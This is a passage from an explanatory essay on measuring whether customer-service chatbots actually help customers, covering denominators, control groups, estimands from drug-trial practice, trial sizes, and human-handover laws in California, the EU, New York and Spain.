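The denominator should include everyone who tried to get help, even people who closed the chat or hung up. The US Social Security phone line's average waiting time, for example, leaves out callers who hang up. The simplest method is to give each customer a case number at first contact, before the bot sorts them, and to keep that number if they later phone or email. Every case then ends in one of a few categories, and the counts in those categories have to add up to the total number of cases.

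This count still leaves out customers who don't ask for help because they have heard that the bot is useless. The company can look for them by checking whether contacts per 1,000 orders fall after the launch, though a fall could also mean that fewer things go wrong.

Lin and colleagues use self-driving cars to show that a figure can mislead without the right denominator. US regulators collect crash reports, which are useful for spotting dangers. But a company whose cars drive more miles will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are safer. One study of Waymo's cars avoided this problem by measuring crashes per mile over 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver. Its comparison with human drivers still depends on whether the humans drove on similar roads in similar conditions. Lin and colleagues conclude that data collected for monitoring can be accurate but unsuitable for comparing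 systems. A support bot's logs have the same weakness, because the company set them up to run the service.

### Step 4: measure everyone's time

A company usually knows how long its agents spend on each chat, but not how long customers spend rephrasing a question for the bot and then explaining it again to an agent. Other people may do some of the work too, such as a daughter who handles the chat for her father. Surveying a random sample of a few hundred customers would give a reasonable estimate of the time spent.

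The company should report agents' time and customers' time separately as well as in total. If the bot saves agents 5 minutes on each of 10,000 contacts but takes 4 more minutes of the customer's time, agents save 833 hours and customers lose 667. The total falls, but customers may not consider the change an improvement.

### Step 5: check outcomes after a fixed delay

Two weeks after first contact, the company asks a random sample of all customers whether their problem is solved. Where it can check this in its own records, for instance by confirming that a refund went through, it should use those instead.

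The delay has to be the same for everyone. If the company asked the bot's customers immediately and the agents' customers after two weeks, the bot's customers would have had less time to discover that a promised refund never came. The right delay depends on the task. Two weeks may be enough for a refund, while the Swedish breast-screening trial needed up to two years of follow-up for missed cancers to appear.

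Many people don't answer surveys, so following up persistently with a small sample of customers can be better than emailing a large sample once. Suppose a company emails 1,000 customers, 600 reply, and 510 of those say their problem is solved. The reported share is 85%, but the true share among the 1,000 could be from 51% to 91%, depending on how many of the 400 who didn't reply had their problem solved. If the company instead phones 300 customers until 285 have answered, and 242 say their problem is solved, the share among those 300 must be between 81% and 86%.

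### Step 6: report by group as well as overall

An average can combine opposite effects, as it did in Alibaba's trial, so the company should also break the results down by group. It should choose the groups before it sees the results, since otherwise it could search for one that makes the bot look good. Sensible ways to group the results include by type of problem, by the customer's age or first language, and by whether the customer wrote or phoned.

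Companies often test bots on simulated customers before launch, which may hide differences between groups. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer-service tasks. The bots' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Speakers of African American Vernacular English had lower success rates than speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations predicted their results less accurately.

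### Step 7: compare with a control group

Some problems resolve without help, so without a control group, a bot gets credit for outcomes it didn't cause. For example, a late parcel arrives whether or not a bot apologised for it. The same thing can happen in benchmarks. Caban cites a review which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one test.

The best control is a group of customers randomly assigned to the old service. If that is impractical, the company can use a *staggered roll-out*, in which it draws lots to decide when each office gets the bot. The offices still waiting serve as the control. The company has to compare offices in the same month, because customers may have different problems in December than in June.

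*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several ways a trial of AI can go wrong even with random assignment. People in the control group may use AI without permission, colleagues may pass on what they learned from it, and the developer may update the model during the trial. The paper recommends fixing the model's version, monitoring who uses AI, and randomising whole teams where people influence each other. It also warns that AI can change the nature of the task, so that a trial measures only the part the model makes easier.

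The paper's 33 guidelines cover only randomised trials, although the paper acknowledges that other designs may be more feasible in some organisations. It also says that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better research.

### Estimands: deciding in advance how to treat awkward cases

Even with random assignment, evaluators have to decide how to count a customer who starts with the bot but gets the answer from a human agent. If they decide after seeing the results, they can choose whichever method gives the result they want. Drug trials have the same problem with patients who stop taking the drug or add another one.

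The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug-testing standards between countries, addressed this in ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). An *estimand* is a precise description of the effect that a trial is supposed to estimate. For the support bot, it could have these parts:

- *Treatments*: the bot answers first and hands over to an agent if the customer asks or if two answers fail, compared with an agent from the start.
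- *Population*: everyone who contacts the company about an order.
- *Variable*: whether the customer's problem is solved 14 days after first contact.
- *Summary*: the difference between the two groups' percentages.

Evaluators must also say how they will handle *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. Examples include a customer giving up or an agent taking over. A customer's failure to answer the survey counts as missing data rather than an intercurrent event.

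Suppose the company randomly assigns 1,000 customers to each group. The agents solve 850 problems. The bot's group has these results:

| What happened in the bot's group | Customers | Problem solved after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with the bot to the end | 600 | 540 |
| An agent took over | 300 | 250 |
| Gave up | 100 | 30* |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 |

*For example, because the parcel arrived.*

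E9(R1) describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each one answers a different question.

- *Treatment policy*: evaluators count the outcome regardless of the event. The result is 82% for the bot's group and 85% for the agents' group, which is what the company needs to know if it plans to deploy the whole arrangement, including handovers.
- *Composite variable*: the event becomes part of the outcome. If giving up always counts as a failure, the bot's group falls to 79%. The same rule has to apply to the agents. If 50 customers gave up on them and 15 of those had their problem solved anyway, the agents' group falls to 83.5%.
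- *Hypothetical*: evaluators estimate what would have happened without the event. If no agents had been available to take over, between 570 and 870 problems would have been solved, depending on how the 300 customers would have fared. The company would need a better estimate than this before it left the bot alone at night.
- *While on treatment*: only what happens before the event counts. This suits a question such as how many false statements the bot makes before a handover. ICH advises evaluators to report the timing of the events as well, which matters here because a bot that hands over quickly has less time to make mistakes.
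- *Principal stratum*: the comparison covers only the kind of people to whom the event would, or would not, happen. Here these might be the customers who would stay with the bot if they got it.

Comparing the bot's success rate on the problems it kept with the agents' overall rate is misleading, and easy to confuse with the last strategy. The bot solved 540 of the 600 problems it kept, or 90%, compared with the agents' 85%, but those 600 problems were probably easier. If agents would have solved 570 of them, the bot did worse on the same problems, and this accounts for the whole loss of 30 solved problems. The company can't check this directly because it doesn't know which customers in the agents' group would have stayed with a bot.

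### A dispute about the framework

*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) agrees that evaluators should define an estimand, but argues that E9(R1) causes confusion by listing intercurrent events before specifying the treatment. It favors writing out the protocol of the trial that would answer the question, called the *target trial*. If that protocol tells patients to stop a drug when they have serious side effects, a patient who stops for that reason has followed it, while one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has deviated from it.

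The same distinction applies to the bot. If the plan is for a human agent to take over after two failed answers, the handover is part of the deployment and needs no special treatment in the analysis. If agents take over because the bot's server has crashed, the customers haven't received the planned service, and evaluators have to decide how to handle them in the analysis.

Hernán and colleagues also think principal-stratum results are of no direct use to decision-makers, because nobody can identify the people the results apply to. A company would do better to define its groups by something it can observe at the start, as Alibaba did when its system labelled the standard problems in both groups. Hernán and colleagues object that "while on treatment" describes a way of handling data rather than a question. That objection seems too strict when the outcome is false statements, since a company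 might reasonably want to know how many its bot makes before a human agent steps in.

Handovers cause a particular problem in non-inferiority trials like the Swedish breast-screening trial. ICH warns that two treatments can look more similar after patients switch or take additional medicines. In the example, agents helped 300 of the bot's customers, so the bot's group partly received the old service. The more chats the agents rescue, the easier it is to show that the bot and agents together are no worse than the old service. That result would be fair for the combination, but it wouldn't justify dismissing the agents.

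The framework is still developing. In December 2025, six years after ICH adopted it, members of an industry-sponsored working group compiled a list of points that needed explaining (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Topics requiring clarification*).

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) had already adapted estimands to AI. Its version specifies a metric, the population it applies to, how evaluators get the data and deal with gaps in it, and how they combine the results. In one of the paper's examples, two simple models predict house prices in California. One has a typical error of about $74,000 and the other about $200,000, yet a standard method of testing on samples of 2,000 areas picked the worse model 75% of the time. This is probably because a few extreme cases, which most samples miss, account for much of the worse model's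 error. A support bot that fails badly on rare problems could likewise pass a small test.

### How many customers the comparison needs

A trial that is too small will often miss a real loss. Suppose agents solve 85% of problems and the company wants to know if the bot lowers this to 82%. Evaluators usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance (called *power*) of detecting one that does. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two shares, the number of cases in each group is approximately:

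*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. For this example, the formula gives:

7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,400

The hypothetical trial, with 1,000 customers in each group, would have had only a 44% chance of detecting the loss. A company could run such a trial, find "no significant difference" and wrongly conclude that the bot was as good as its agents.

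Other choices change the number considerably:

| Design | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| Fall from 85% to 82% | 2,400 |
| Fall from 85% to 83.5% | 9,250 |
| Giving up counts as failure: fall from 83.5% to 79% | 1,180 |
| Fall from 85% to 82%, with a 0.5% risk of a false finding | 4,070 |
| Fall from 85% to 82%, randomising offices of 100 customers* | 4,800 |

*Assumes that 1% of the variation in outcomes is between offices.*

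Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. In this example, counting customers who give up as failures widens the difference and so halves the number of cases, which is one reason to settle the estimand before calculating the size of the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the 0.5% threshold for new claims about the effects of AI.

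These numbers are for cases with known outcomes. If only 60% of customers can be reached after two weeks, the company needs 4,000 in each group to get 2,400 answers. Results for small subgroups will be much less precise. If one customer in ten is over 75, a trial with 2,400 cases per group includes about 240 of these customers in each, which is enough to detect a fall of about 10 points but not one of 3.

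If the rates in the trial were exactly 85% and 82%, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from 0.9 to 5.1 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a standard form for reporting such a result. For the bot, it would read, "Among customers who contacted the company about an order in May, assignment to the bot rather than an agent lowered the share with a solved problem after 14 days by 3 points (0.9 to 5.1)." A claim such as "the bot resolves 90% of chats" can't be put in this form, because it includes neither a comparison nor a description of the chats it covers.

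### Difficulties, and what evaluators can do about them

Phoning 4,800 customers for five minutes each takes 400 hours. A company with a million chats a year can spare that time, but a dental practice can't. The practice could still keep a log, count the people who gave up and phone 100 patients. The calls would estimate the share of solved problems to within about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious failure. The randomised-trial guidelines express scepticism about lighter versions, because a strength in one part of a study doesn't make up for a weakness in another. That objection is right for claims that AI caused an effect, but a practice can find out without a trial if a third of its patients abandon the chat.

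Sometimes the original task was flawed. The old agents may have been rude, or the phone line almost impossible to get through to. Describing the original task doesn't commit anyone to preserving it. If the company thinks part of the old service was pointless, it can drop it and record the reason. A bad original service also makes a weak comparison, since nearly anything would improve on it. Evaluators could add a third group that gets a cheap improvement without AI, such as the plain online form that worked well for a GP practice in Oxfordshire.

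Other deployments, such as a bot that answers at 3am when the company never had staff, have no earlier version to compare with. The control group can be people who do whatever they would have done without the AI, as in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots. Some effects appear only after people have changed their habits, so a short trial would miss them. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call these *second-order effects* in *Reality Check* and argue that studying them requires observing real use as well as testing a model's outputs. A company that replaced human agents with a bot could keep a small random share of customers on the old service for a year or more, provided it still has agents who can run it.

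The hardest problem is that the deployer usually controls the data. Lin and colleagues point out that the organisation with the best access to the evidence often has an interest in the result. Excluding that organisation would make many evaluations impossible, so they propose an "evaluation contract" that states what is being measured, for whom and under what conditions, how the data were produced, and who may examine them. Outside auditors could then check the conclusions. The proposal is still conceptual, and a deployer with something to hide has little reason to sign such a contract voluntarily.

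Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark but not a company's customer service from last year, yet outside checks are rare even for benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Differences in test settings could explain many of these gaps.

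### Who can require the evidence

A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. It can insist on a count of everyone who arrived, a written definition of success, notice of model updates and permission to contact a random sample of users. A hospital or a large retailer may get these terms, but a small shop will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

Legislators have mostly focused on guaranteeing customers access to a person. This protects customers a bot fails, even if nobody measures how many there are. But a company that must offer handovers has little use for an estimate of how its bot would perform without them.

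California enacted such a law, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026), and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. During business hours, these businesses must let customers use their website to request a human agent, and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). They must also disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot.

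The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee used the term "chatbot purgatory" for an endless loop of automated replies, which it considered especially harmful in matters such as debts and healthcare. An earlier version of the bill set a five-minute limit, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised as too rigid. The final version instead requires a "good-faith effort", which is more flexible but harder to check. Neither rule would test whether the person who answers can solve the customer's problem.

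New rules on the right to ask for a person instead of a chatbot were coming into effect in Ireland in July 2026 (Connaught Telegraph, 2026, *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot*). The rules come from the European Union (Wilson, 2026, *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*). New York City has proposed rules that would require businesses to offer a simple way to reach a person and to make their automated service give relevant help (Davy, 2026, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*). The New York rules were still a proposal as of November 2026.

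Spain's Law 10/2025 also regulates how companies measure their service. It covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, and large companies in other sectors. Banks and telecoms companies mainly follow separate rules. The law has been in force since 28 December 2025. KPMG (2026) says companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, but the law's preamble in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2025), mentions only six months.

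Under the Spanish law, companies may use AI, but a bot can't be the only way to get help, and customers can ask for a person at any time. The law firm Monlex (2026) summarises the time limit as 95% of such requests answered "on average" in under three minutes. That wording mixes the average wait with the share of customers answered within the limit. If 90 callers wait one minute and 10 wait ten minutes, the average is under two minutes, but only 90% get through within three minutes.

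It also matters when a call counts as attended. Under the law, a company has "effectively" attended to a call once the caller can explain why they are calling and ask for personal attention, according to Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026). A bot that picks up after ten seconds might meet that condition while the caller is still waiting for a person.

Spanish law requires companies to have accredited auditors check every year that their published quality figures are reliable and precise. This gives outsiders regular access to data that companies otherwise keep to themselves. But auditors confirmed the US Social Security phone line's figures even though they counted an hour's wait for a callback as zero. A Spanish auditor who only checks the arithmetic could approve a similar figure, so the audit should also cover which customers the company counts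 and when it starts measuring their wait.
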